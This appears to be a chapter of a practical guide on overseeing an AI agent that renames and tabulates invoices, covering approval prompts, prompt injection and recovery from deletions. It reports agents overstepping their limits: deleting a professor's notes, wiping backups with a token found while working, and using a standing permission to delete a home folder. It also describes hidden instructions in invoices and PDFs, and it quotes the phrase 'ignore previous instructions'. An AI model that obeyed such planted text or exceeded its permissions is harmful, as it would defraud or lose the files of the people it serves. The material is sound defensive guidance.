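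Most mistakes in the invoice job would never reach this reviewer, because the agent can make them inside its own folder. The reviewer may also approve an action because it looks minor, such as deleting one rent invoice. Yang and colleagues found that, even when the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. In nearly all of them, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible or small.

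### Judging the effect instead of the command

All the reviewers so far judge an action mostly by its text, which may not show what the action will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and recompiles a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects, it also deletes the source code and its history, yet the approval prompt would be identical in both.

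Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment that contains the project.
2. It runs the command there without network access and records what the command does.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of the files that changed, the secrets that the command read and the connections that it tried to make.
4. A second model compares the report with the user's request and either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. If it restores the snapshot, it tells the agent why.

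The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| Method | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
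| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's reviewer prevented harm largely by refusing when it had no report, but with the report, the same model could tell the dangerous tasks from their twins. Harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7% when the report left out the changed text inside files. In one case, the report showed that a database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes during what was supposed to be an update. The reviewer stopped the command, which had dropped three tables.

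YoloFS's approval prompts are also a step in this direction because they name a path instead of a command, but they appear before anyone knows what the command will do to the file. Like staging, Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated environment. Wu and colleagues used a model as the reviewer, so their experiment doesn't prove that people decide better with such a report. But a person who sees only a script's name needs the report at least as much as a model does.

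### Approvals for a batch job

The rule for deciding which extracted values to review also works for approvals, in a slightly different form. If *b* is the probability that the action is wrong, *d* the probability that the person notices, *L* the loss and *t* the cost of the person's time, a question makes sense if

*b* × *d* × *L* > *t*.

An approval question that takes ten seconds to answer costs about €0.06 if the owner's time is worth €20 an hour. Copying an invoice into `output` under a wrong name might have a 1% chance of error and cost €1 to fix, because the original is still there. If the owner notices one such error in ten, the question saves €0.001 on average, which is less than it costs to answer. Deleting a file that merely resembles another might be wrong in 5% of cases and cost €200. If the owner can compare both documents and notices half of the errors, the question saves €5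 on average and would be worth several minutes. These numbers are invented, but the two cases differ so much that more realistic numbers would hardly change the result.

The formula treats each question separately, but in practice every unnecessary question probably lowers *d* for the ones that matter. Suppose one of 1,200 prompts hides a dangerous command, and the owner catches such commands at the testers' rates of 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards. The chance of catching it is then about 5.5%. Approving every file individually, at ten seconds each, would take the owner more than three hours, and they would still almost certainly miss the command.

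#### Which actions need a question?

Deletion, overwriting and sending have large values of *L* because they can be irreversible. Everything else can run without approval inside a sandbox that protects the originals. If a job doesn't need one of these three actions, forbidding it is better than asking for approval. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at the health company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages or emails to other people.

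Users can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask for approval even in auto mode. Anthropic warns that such a rule matches only the beginning of a command. A rule for `git push` misses `git -C folder push`, so the sandbox is still necessary. Anthropic also lists actions that no mode approves automatically, such as `rm` commands on locations that Claude Code treats as critical.

Cowork has three approval settings. In "Manually approve", it asks before each action, and in "Automatically approve", a reviewer checks the actions. In "Skip all approvals", nothing checks them, as Anthropic explains for the version in its browser extension. Anthropic advises approving sensitive work manually, which can work for a short task with a handful of questions, though the advice seems to conflict with the 13.6% from its own study. For 1,200 files, manual approval would recreate the conditions in which the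 testers did worst.

#### What should the question contain?

A program should work out the facts in the question from the files themselves. The agent's own summary can't be the basis, as the photo folder showed. The most useful facts are:

- how many files the action affects, and their total size
- which files it would delete or replace, by name
- whether any of them are outside the agreed folder
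- what has changed inside a document, if the action edits its contents
- whether the owner could reverse the action, and how

File counts are particularly useful in approval prompts because the owner often knows roughly how many files to expect. Someone who believes a folder contains a few temporary files will stop when they see 15,000, even if they don't understand the command.

The program should group similar files into one decision and list unusual files separately, so that the owner doesn't miss one strange file among a thousand normal ones. For each group, it should also offer an option besides yes and no, such as "move to a separate folder", so that an unsure owner doesn't have to choose between deleting a file and stopping the job.

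An approval should also be narrow. If a Codex user overrules the reviewer, the permission covers only one retry of that exact action. An "allow always" button also approves later actions. In one of the losses described earlier, an agent used such a permission to delete a home folder.

#### Is anyone still reading?

The owner can test their own attention with the method from Anthropic's study. Before reading a list of new file names, they can have a program change ten random lines in a copy, for instance by swapping the supplier, and then read the copy. If they find eight of the ten changes, they probably notice about 80% of similar errors. If they also find 12 real errors, the list contains roughly 12 / 0.8 = 15, so they have missed about three. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to see as the real ones. The owner then corrects the real errors in the original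 list and deletes the copy. An owner who finds only three of the ten changes should shorten the list or take a break.

### The approvals in the invoice job

The permission plan for the invoices sets the approval policy to `never`, so Codex can't ask for approval during the job. Instead, the owner makes decisions between stages, after the agent has stopped and a program has prepared the facts.

The first decision concerns the manifest. The program sorts its 1,200 lines into those that passed every test and those that didn't, and shows something like this:

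```
Copy PDFs from originals to output

Ready to copy                      1,187
Waiting for a decision                13
    supplier not on the list           9
    unreadable                         2
    same new name                      2   scan_0417, scan_0893

Deletes: 0    Overwrites: 0    Leaves the folder: 0
```

The owner looks at all 13 exceptions and a random sample of the other 1,187 files, then approves those 1,187 together. The two Hartmann invoices appear in the last group, where the owner can open them and see that one is a correction. If each file had its own prompt, the two invoices would have been nearly 500 prompts apart.

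Next, identical files go to `output/duplicates` without a separate question, and the program shows similar but non-identical pairs side by side with the differences highlighted. Rent invoices, for example, have the same amount and supplier but different months and invoice numbers. If there are 20 such pairs, the owner has made about 35 decisions so far, which is fewer than the 50 prompts after which the testers refused only one dangerous command in 20.

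The most expensive mistakes become possible when the spreadsheet is used outside the folder, for instance as a payment file for the bank. The approval request at this point should show where the money is going, for example 212 payments totalling €184,300, with three to account numbers the firm has never used. The owner can compare the total with a normal month and call the three suppliers on a number the firm already had. Each amount still needs to be checked against its PDF, because a single wrong invoice would hardly change the total.

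The agent never asks for permission to delete anything during the job. If the owner wants to delete the duplicates, they can look through the folder and move it to the trash by hand after the agent has finished and the year's accounts have balanced.

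## What happens when a document contains instructions to the agent?

Most of the losses described so far were accidents, but someone can also write a document that makes an agent act against its user. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the agent's prompt mixes the user's request with the text of the documents.

### Why a model can't reliably tell data from instructions

Markers in the prompt show where each part begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow the user than a document. But this is only a tendency, because the model uses every part of the prompt in the same way, to predict the next piece of text.

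In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Someone types a database command into a web form that asks for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the typed text, so that the database never treats that text as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from other text in this way, so David C thinks it may never be possible to fully prevent prompt injection.

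Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in the invoices wouldn't work either. A genuine invoice may contain an instruction to deduct a €40 credit or to treat an earlier invoice as void, and the agent needs this information to fill in the spreadsheet correctly.

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration in which Claude and Codex received an algebra quiz as a PDF, with a request for worked answers. The file contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway.

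### Why incoming documents are a special case

Invoices, job applications and emails are more likely to contain hidden instructions than the owner's holiday photos, because they often come from strangers who know that the recipient will process them and who may profit from the result. David C gives the example of an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for an interview.

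Criminals already try this with invoices. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. They contained fake invoices for about $88,000 and mostly went to financial controllers. The visible text was an ordinary fraud attempt with a discount that would soon expire, but the emails also contained hidden instructions for AI agents. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found other emails that month designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

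### One invoice in three set-ups

Suppose `scan_0633.pdf` looks like a bill but contains an invisible instruction to AI agents. If the agent follows it, the harm depends on what the agent can access.

| Set-up | What the agent could send to the attacker | What the agent could change |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Any file the owner can open, including the tax records | Any file the owner can change |
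| Sandbox with network | Any file the sandbox lets it read | Files in `output` |
| Sandbox without network | Nothing, if it has no connected apps or web tools either | Files in `output` |

An agent with full access could also send emails in the firm's name if the owner's email program is open. A sandbox with network access still exposes all 1,200 invoices and, under Claude Code's default settings, almost everything else on the computer.

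Even without a network, an agent that reads all the invoices in one session could follow the hidden line and enter the attacker's account number for Hartmann and every other supplier. That would cost the firm far more than a false bill for €240.

### When can an attacker steal data?

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together make data theft possible:

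- the agent can read private data
- it reads text that an attacker could have written
- it has a way to send data out

An attacker can steal data only if one session combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. Dartmouth advises keeping financial records out of connected folders, which would remove the private data, but the agent has to read such records to do this job. The invoices are also the untrusted text, so the owner can only remove the agent's ability to send data out.

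The ways an agent can leak data aren't always obvious. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how a researcher used a PDF to make the agent in Notion, a note-taking app, leak a client list through its web search. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could leak data. Anthropic warns that the network limits in its own Cowork don't apply to its web search and web fetch tools or to connected apps, so the owner has to turn those off separately.

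Splitting the work into two sessions helps only if no dangerous text passes between them. Suppose an agent without network access copies a hidden instruction into a notes column of `invoices.csv`, and another agent with access to the firm's email and customer files later reads that column. All three conditions then hold again.

In January 2026, two days after Cowork launched, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a malicious document could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker (The Decoder, *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*). Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and announced an update to Cowork's virtual machine. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) traces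 the flaw to an October 2025 report about Claude Code, which Anthropic had acknowledged without fixing the problem.

### How often do attacks succeed?

In July 2026, the company Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic commissioned the test but did not see the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft, password theft or financial fraud.

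| Models and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode, so most of their protection came from the models themselves rather than the automated reviewer. The reviewer mattered more in Codex, where it reduced successful attacks by about two thirds.

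If all 720 attempts were independent, a result of zero would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario are likely to end the same way. Counting each scenario only once raises the upper limit to about 4%.

Trajectory Labs built one set of browser tools for both products, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, but an invoice job doesn't need a browser. Since the test, OpenAI has released a new version of Auto-review, and newer models have appeared.

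Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attackers who can adapt to their target may do much better. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) first tested models with a fixed set of attacks, which succeeded in 0.8% of cases against GPT-5.5 and never against Opus 4.7. They then pooled attacks refined by two automated systems and seven human experts. In a set of banking tasks, at least one of these attacks worked in 19.0% of cases against GPT-5.5 and 14.3% against Opus 4.7.

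Willison responded to Anthropic's results by asking for more independent confirmation, and still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that succeeded 80% of the time. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) writes that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never treated malicious text as instructions.

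#### False values are easier to inject

An attacker can sometimes succeed by getting the agent to record one wrong number, without any obviously harmful action. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn business documents, such as supplier quotes and shipping lists, into structured records. Injected instructions succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. The success rate was 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, 55.8% for GPT-4o, and between 84% and 90% for three small open models.

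Instructions to enter a false value succeeded most often, in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45% of trials with Claude Sonnet, which resisted almost all other kinds of instruction. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction, whereas an order to ignore the user is easier to recognise as an attack.

These rates are probably too high for current models reading real invoices. In half the trials, the malicious instruction was at the end of the user's prompt rather than in the document. Across all models, instructions in documents worked 57.0% of the time, and those in the prompt worked 73.2% of the time. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the paper identifies the Claude model as Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. Even so, a model that reliably refuses to send files to a stranger may still enter a false price.

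### A separate model call for each invoice

David C recommends limiting a model's rights to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. A supplier isn't allowed to open the firm's tax records or edit another supplier's invoice, so the model shouldn't be able to do either while reading that supplier's bill.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a design called map-reduce that suits batches. The "map" step processes each document separately, and the "reduce" step combines the results. For the invoices, it could work like this:

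1. A program sends one PDF to the model with fixed instructions. The model has no tools in this call and sees no other document.
2. The model returns only fixed fields: supplier, date, invoice number, three amounts, due date and account number.
3. The program checks the form of each value. If the answer contains anything else, a person looks at the invoice.
4. Once the model has read every invoice, ordinary code builds the manifest, copies the files and writes the spreadsheet.

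A hidden line in `scan_0633.pdf` can now change only the record for that invoice. It can't redirect Hartmann's payments, because the model processes Hartmann's invoice in a separate call and can't write to the spreadsheet.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model call checks each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is one of those invoices. Instructions in a malicious file can at most cause that file to be counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending a real one.

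They also examine a less strict design for an assistant that sorts files, in which the agent commits to a list of commands before it reads any document. An attacker then couldn't add commands but might still influence which files the commands affect. For example, an agent that can only find and move files could still move confidential ones to a public network drive.

The map-reduce design has drawbacks. The program has to repeat the instructions in 1,200 calls, and the model can't detect that one invoice corrects another, so ordinary code has to compare the invoice numbers. Some jobs can't be divided this way, such as summarising a dispute from fifty letters that refer to one another.

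Someone also has to write the program, and Willison points out that defences of this kind help developers but not people who combine ready-made tools. An owner who can't program could give an agent a few made-up invoices and ask it to write the program. The owner would then run the program on the real invoices, so the agent that can write and run code never reads a supplier's text.

### Checks on the returned values

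Besides using the fixed list of suppliers, the program can require amounts to be numbers and limit invoice numbers to 20 characters, allowing only letters, digits and hyphens. That leaves little room for an instruction to the next agent. These limits create some manual work, because a person has to handle new suppliers and unusual invoice numbers.

A free-text comments field is riskier. In one trial by Watson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet ignored an instruction to change a price to $0.01, entered the real total of $11,040 and reported the attempt in a notes field. In another, it warned that a document contained a confidential reference number but repeated the number in the warning. A yes/no field for suspicious text would keep the warning without copying the text.

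False values can still pass every format and arithmetic check. The hidden line could supply a net amount, tax and total that add up, along with the attacker's real account number. The comparison with the supplier's previous account would catch the change, but a new supplier has no previous account to compare.

A false amount hidden in an invoice can be harder to catch than one printed on it, because the owner might look at the page, approve a bill for €240 and then pay the €2,400 in the spreadsheet. Comparing the spreadsheet with the visible page before paying prevents this. If the page might be wrong too, the owner needs another source, such as the order or the delivery note.

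### Scanning the documents

A scanner can look for hidden instructions before the model reads a file. Searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" doesn't help much, because an attacker can word the same request in many ways. For PDFs, the scanner needs the original file, because extracting the text removes evidence that some of it was invisible.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested two kinds of scanner on artificial PDFs. One that received only the extracted text found about 25% of the files with injected instructions. Another that also examined the PDF's structure missed only 2 of 973 such files, but falsely flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag about 48 of 1,200 harmless invoices, which a person could check in well under an hour.

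Real invoices may be harder, because all the test files were one-page documents from the same generator and none were scans. The scanner also did poorly on some hiding methods missing from its training data. For one of them, it scored the malicious file above its harmless twin in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

### Showing the model an image

The program can also convert a document's text to an image before the model reads it. Models are less likely to follow instructions in images than in text, probably because their training mostly teaches them to follow text instructions. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang and colleagues compared text and images using documents that contained instructions to use a tool.

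| Model | Attacks that worked with text | With an image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% |

The researchers also compared their method with three text-based defences, using three other attacks and three models. With images, at least one attack worked in 3.6% of cases. The best text-based defence, which rewrites documents to remove injections, let through 12.5% to 32.1% and made the models worse at answering questions about the documents. None of these attacks had been adapted to the defences. When attackers could adapt, the rate for GPT-5.4 mini with images rose to 17.8%.

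Images usually cost about ten times as much to process as the text they replace. The total cost at most doubled in the researchers' tests, but their prompts also contained long tool descriptions. The increase could be larger for a short call that reads one invoice. Models also misread exact characters more often in images, so the check digits in account numbers become more useful.

For PDFs with a text layer, the owner can have the program convert each page to an image of how it appears on screen. Invisible text, like Howard's extra problem, would then never reach the model, though very small or pale text might. Scanned invoices are already images, so converting them adds no protection.

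### Cutting off the way out

Network limits prevent data theft even if the model follows every hidden instruction, provided they cover every route by which data could leave. They barely hinder the invoice job, but they hinder other work more. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits browsing to saved pages and turns off agent mode and deep research, a tool for longer web investigations. The setting doesn't affect Codex, which has its own network controls. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

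The program that reads the invoices needs an internet connection if the model runs on another company's servers. But the program's code sets where it connects, and the model can only return values for the fixed fields. The owner can therefore allow connections to the model's address and block all others.

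## What can be undone afterwards?

Some mistakes will get past every guardrail described so far, and the owner then has to repair the damage. Restoring files to an earlier state brings back a deleted invoice, but it doesn't undo an email that has already gone out. The sender can only compensate with another action, such as sending a correction. Delaying an action until someone accepts it also makes it possible to stop a mistake while it is still harmless.

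### The usual means of recovery

Finder on a Mac and Explorer on Windows move deleted files to the trash or recycle bin. Files deleted with `rm` or overwritten don't go there. Recovery software can sometimes find the old data on the disk, but solid-state drives often clear the space soon after a deletion.

| Means of recovery | What it can bring back | How an agent can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Trash | Files deleted through Finder or Explorer | By deleting in the shell, overwriting, or emptying the trash |
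| Synchronised folder on a second computer | Usually nothing, once the change has synced | No further step needed |
| Version history in cloud storage | Deleted files and earlier versions, for a limited time | By deleting them permanently through a signed-in browser or a connected app |
| Git | Files as they were when someone last committed (saved) them to the history | By deleting the `.git` folder or rewriting the history |
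| Snapshot on the same disk | All files at the time of the snapshot | By deleting it with administrator rights, or filling the disk |
| Copy on a disconnected drive | All files at the time of the copy | It can't, until someone reconnects the drive |

Sync programs copy deletions as well as new files, so a second computer with the same synced folder isn't a backup. If that computer was off when the files were deleted, you can start it without an internet connection and copy the files elsewhere before the deletion syncs. Otherwise, recovery depends on the old versions on the provider's servers, as it did for the family photos that Claude Cowork deleted.

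Git stores only what someone has committed. Programmers often tell it to ignore large data files and files that contain passwords, so those files aren't in the history. A folder of scans could easily be on the ignore list. The history is also on the same disk as the project unless someone has copied it elsewhere.

A snapshot takes up little space at first because it shares all unchanged data with the current files. When a program changes a file, the system keeps the old data for the snapshot and writes the new data elsewhere. Some systems delete old snapshots when space runs short, so an agent that fills the disk with temporary files may cause the system to delete them. Snapshots also miss any version of a file that is saved and overwritten between them. If the owner saves a corrected spreadsheet at 10:05 and the agent overwrites it at 10:50, neither the 10:00 snapshot nor the 11:00 one will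 contain the corrected version.

### A law professor's lecture notes

According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November 2026 to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted the whole syllabus for the current term and a year of notes on constitutional law.

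Baude published the conversation, and Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that a message in which Claude admitted the mistake was there after lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent's explanation: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." This doesn't explain much, and a model can produce such a sentence without any record of what went wrong. Cross notes that it isn't publicly known which model was used or how it accessed the files. The cause could have been a misunderstanding, a software bug or overly broad permissions.

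Baude restored all the lost files from Dropbox's version history. He told the story on X because other users might find it useful, according to Карпенко (2026), *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*.

The recovery worked partly because Baude learned of the deletion within hours, from Claude's message. If Claude had cut the last two pages from one lecture and reported success, Baude might not have noticed until that lecture was due again a year later. By then, the old version could have expired.

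Cross concludes that whatever is used to recover files must be outside the agent's reach, and recommends Git, Dropbox or a cloud backup with a history that nobody can alter. Git meets this condition only if a copy of its history is stored somewhere the agent has no permission to change, because the deletion of 48,000 files described earlier also damaged the local history.

### A television season without a backup

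In mid-October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the entire edited season of the Swedish version of the reality show *The Challenge*, due to start on 22 November, was gone. Its sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the project beyond recovery. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises that report and puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

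TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show by mistake, with no AI involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said a backup had failed. The case shouldn't count as damage by an agent, because the accusation came from unnamed sources and was denied by a named executive after an investigation. Some coverage mixed the two versions. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives TV4's explanation under the headline but repeats the story about the agent in the text.

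Nobody could restore the season, whoever had deleted it. A backup can fail because it stopped weeks earlier without anyone noticing, left out a folder, or needs a password that nobody has. People often discover this only when they need the files.

The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the show again, but the premiere moved to 2027. Similarly, an owner who backs up the invoice PDFs but not the checked spreadsheet could lose the seven hours or so that a person spent checking the agent's drafts, along with every decision about duplicates and unclear suppliers.

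### Backups within the agent's reach

The same accident can delete both files and their backups. Cross mentions a Cursor agent, running on a Claude model, that reportedly deleted both the live data and the backups of a company called PocketOS. The agent had come across an access token, a digital key that gives whoever uses it certain rights, while fixing a problem in a test environment.

The invoice owner should therefore keep passwords and tokens for the backup out of the account in which the agent runs. Having a second computer fetch the copies is also safer than having the agent's computer send them, because the agent's computer then needs no permission to write to the backup. Some cloud storage can lock each version until a set date, so that neither the agent nor the owner can delete it before then.

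The same applies to version history. An agent that can operate a browser may be able to delete old versions on the storage provider's website if the owner is signed in. The separate account in the permission plan prevents this, because it isn't signed in to the firm's cloud storage.

### Systems that roll back an agent's work

Researchers have built rollback into the agent's environment, so the user doesn't have to remember to make a backup. YoloFS, described earlier, leaves the real files alone until the user commits the changes. NaSh, an experimental shell that takes requests in ordinary language, uses an inverse overlay, which means that the command changes the real files at once and the system stores the old versions separately in case the user wants them back.

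An inverse overlay suits work where most changes are right, because other programs can use the results immediately and nobody has to commit them. But those programs can also act on a mistake before anyone undoes it. If the owner edits a spreadsheet after the agent does, restoring the version from before the agent's edits would also remove the owner's.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) treats each step as a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. The system saves the state of the files, runs the command and restores the saved state if the step fails. This added 14.5% to the running time, or about 1.8 seconds per transaction. At that rate, a separate transaction for each of the 1,200 invoices would add 36 minutes. Using one transaction for every 200 invoices would add 11 seconds in total, but a single failure could then discard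 199 good results.

Automatic rollback also needs a sign that a step has failed. When `mv` overwrites the original Hartmann invoice, the command succeeds, so nothing triggers a rollback. A program would have to count the files before and after the step and treat a missing file as a failure.

DeltaBox aims to make checkpoints (saved states of the agent's environment) fast enough to use often. When checkpoints are frequent, going back to the last one loses less work. A checkpoint is generally quicker if it stores only what has changed since the previous one.

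Cordon extends transactions to tool actions beyond files. This is harder than restoring a folder, because restoring the user's computer doesn't undo changes on another company's server. A system that includes such actions in a transaction has to either delay them until the end or have another action that compensates for each one.

### What rollback can't reach

For most of the invoice job, restoring files is enough. The harm becomes harder to reverse once the results leave the folder.

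| Action | Can a restore undo it? | How to compensate | How to delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming an invoice | Yes | Not needed | Approve the manifest first |
| Sending an email | No | Send a correction | Save it as a draft |
| Uploading a file | No | Delete the upload and ask recipients to delete their copies | Put it in a folder for a person to upload |
| Leaking a password | No | Change the password | Keep it away from the agent |
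| Paying a wrong amount | No | Ask for a refund or a credit | Schedule the payment for a later day |
| Cutting a budget because of wrong totals | No | Correct the budget and tell everyone affected | Wait until someone has checked the totals |

Compensation rarely restores the original situation. The supplier that received €7,100 instead of €1,100 may return the difference, but the firm is short €6,000 in the meantime, and a supplier that has gone bankrupt may never repay it. If the agent emailed a price list to a competitor, the firm can ask the competitor to delete it, but the competitor will still know any prices it has read.

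A delay avoids these problems only if someone uses the time to check, for example by reviewing a list of 212 payments before they go out on Thursday. Waiting can also cost money, such as when an early-payment discount expires, so a one-day delay often makes more sense than a week-long one.

Compensating also requires a record of what happened. For each row of the spreadsheet, the program should record the source PDF, the date of the run and the model that read the PDF. The owner should note who received the spreadsheet and which payments relied on it. If the agent turns out to have misread one supplier's layout, the owner can find every payment to that supplier and everyone who used the wrong totals.

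A restore can also create new errors, because it doesn't undo what has happened outside the files. Suppose the firm pays its 212 invoices on Thursday and then restores Wednesday's spreadsheet because of a damaged column. All the invoices now appear unpaid, and the next payment run could send out €184,300 a second time. Restoring old settings can bring back a password that someone changed after a leak. Before using restored files, the owner has to compare them with the bank statement and redo any correct changes made since the copy was made.

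### What to save for the invoices

The permission plan already includes a copy of the 1,200 PDFs on a disconnected drive. The owner should also save the checksums, last year's spreadsheet, and the list of suppliers with their account numbers to that drive. The instructions, the program and the approved manifest should go there too, so that the job can be repeated.

The backup also needs a new copy whenever a person finishes part of the work, such as the decisions about duplicates or the corrected amounts. Each copy should have the date in its name and should not replace earlier ones, since the latest copy may already contain an error. The agent has to be idle while the drive is connected.

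If a scanned invoice takes up half a megabyte, the whole folder is 600 MB, so there is little reason to use a complicated system to save space. Thirty daily copies and twelve monthly ones would take about 25 GB, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### How long to keep it

A copy has to last until someone is likely to notice that a file is missing, and 30 days of version history may be too short for that. Suppose the agent overwrites the original Hartmann invoice of 14 March on 20 March. The invoice is due on 13 April, and the old version disappears from the history on 19 April. Hartmann sends a reminder two weeks after the due date, on 27 April. The owner then looks for the original, which has been gone for eight days.

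The owner should therefore keep the copy made before the job at least until the accounts for the year are finished. Tax rules in many countries require a firm to keep invoices for several years anyway. After a leak or prompt injection, the agent's session log is also worth keeping because it shows which files the agent read.

Some storage services limit how many versions they keep, either instead of or as well as how many days they keep them. If the limit is 500 and the agent saves the same spreadsheet after each of 1,200 invoices, the version from before the job will be gone before the run is half finished. The agent can avoid this by saving each result in its own file and building the spreadsheet once at the end.

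### Rehearsing the restore

Before the job, the owner should restore the whole backup to a new, empty folder, if possible on another computer. Restoring over the real files is risky because a defective backup could replace good originals. It helps to note how long the restore takes and which passwords it needs.

On a Mac, this command in the `originals` folder creates a list of checksums one level up:

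`shasum -a 256 *.pdf > ../before.txt`

The owner moves `before.txt` to the backup drive, where the agent can't change it, and then copies it next to the restored folder. This command, run in the restored folder, checks every file on the list:

`shasum -a 256 -c ../before.txt`

The checksum tool prints "OK" for each intact file and reports an error for any that is missing or different. Opening 20 files by hand is a much weaker test. If 12 of the 1,200 restored files were damaged, a random 20 would have an 82% chance of including none of them. But a few files are still worth opening, because a placeholder for a file in the cloud can pass the checksum test if it was already a placeholder when the checksum list was made.

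The rehearsal should include restoring an earlier version of the spreadsheet from the cloud service. Restoring a single file often uses different menus from restoring a whole folder, and both are easier to learn before anything has gone wrong.

### Noticing a loss in time

Archived invoices should never change, so a program can compare them with the list of checksums every week and report any difference. The spreadsheet changes, but the number of rows and the total for any month the firm has closed should stay the same. If they don't, someone has either made a late correction or damaged the file.

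The check has to run often enough to leave time for recovery before old versions expire. With 30 days of history and a monthly check, the owner might discover a loss on the day the last good version disappears. A weekly check leaves at least 23 days to restore the files. The program should send a message even when everything is fine, because silence could mean that the check has stopped running.

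If a file is missing, the first steps matter more than speed:

1. Stop the agent and pause syncing on every computer. Don't ask the agent to repair the damage, since it may make things worse.
2. Write down when the loss probably happened, and save the session log.
3. Restore the last good copy to a new folder.
4. Compare it with the current files and bring back only what is missing or damaged, so that later correct changes survive.
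5. Check whether anyone has sent, paid or decided anything on the basis of the damaged files.
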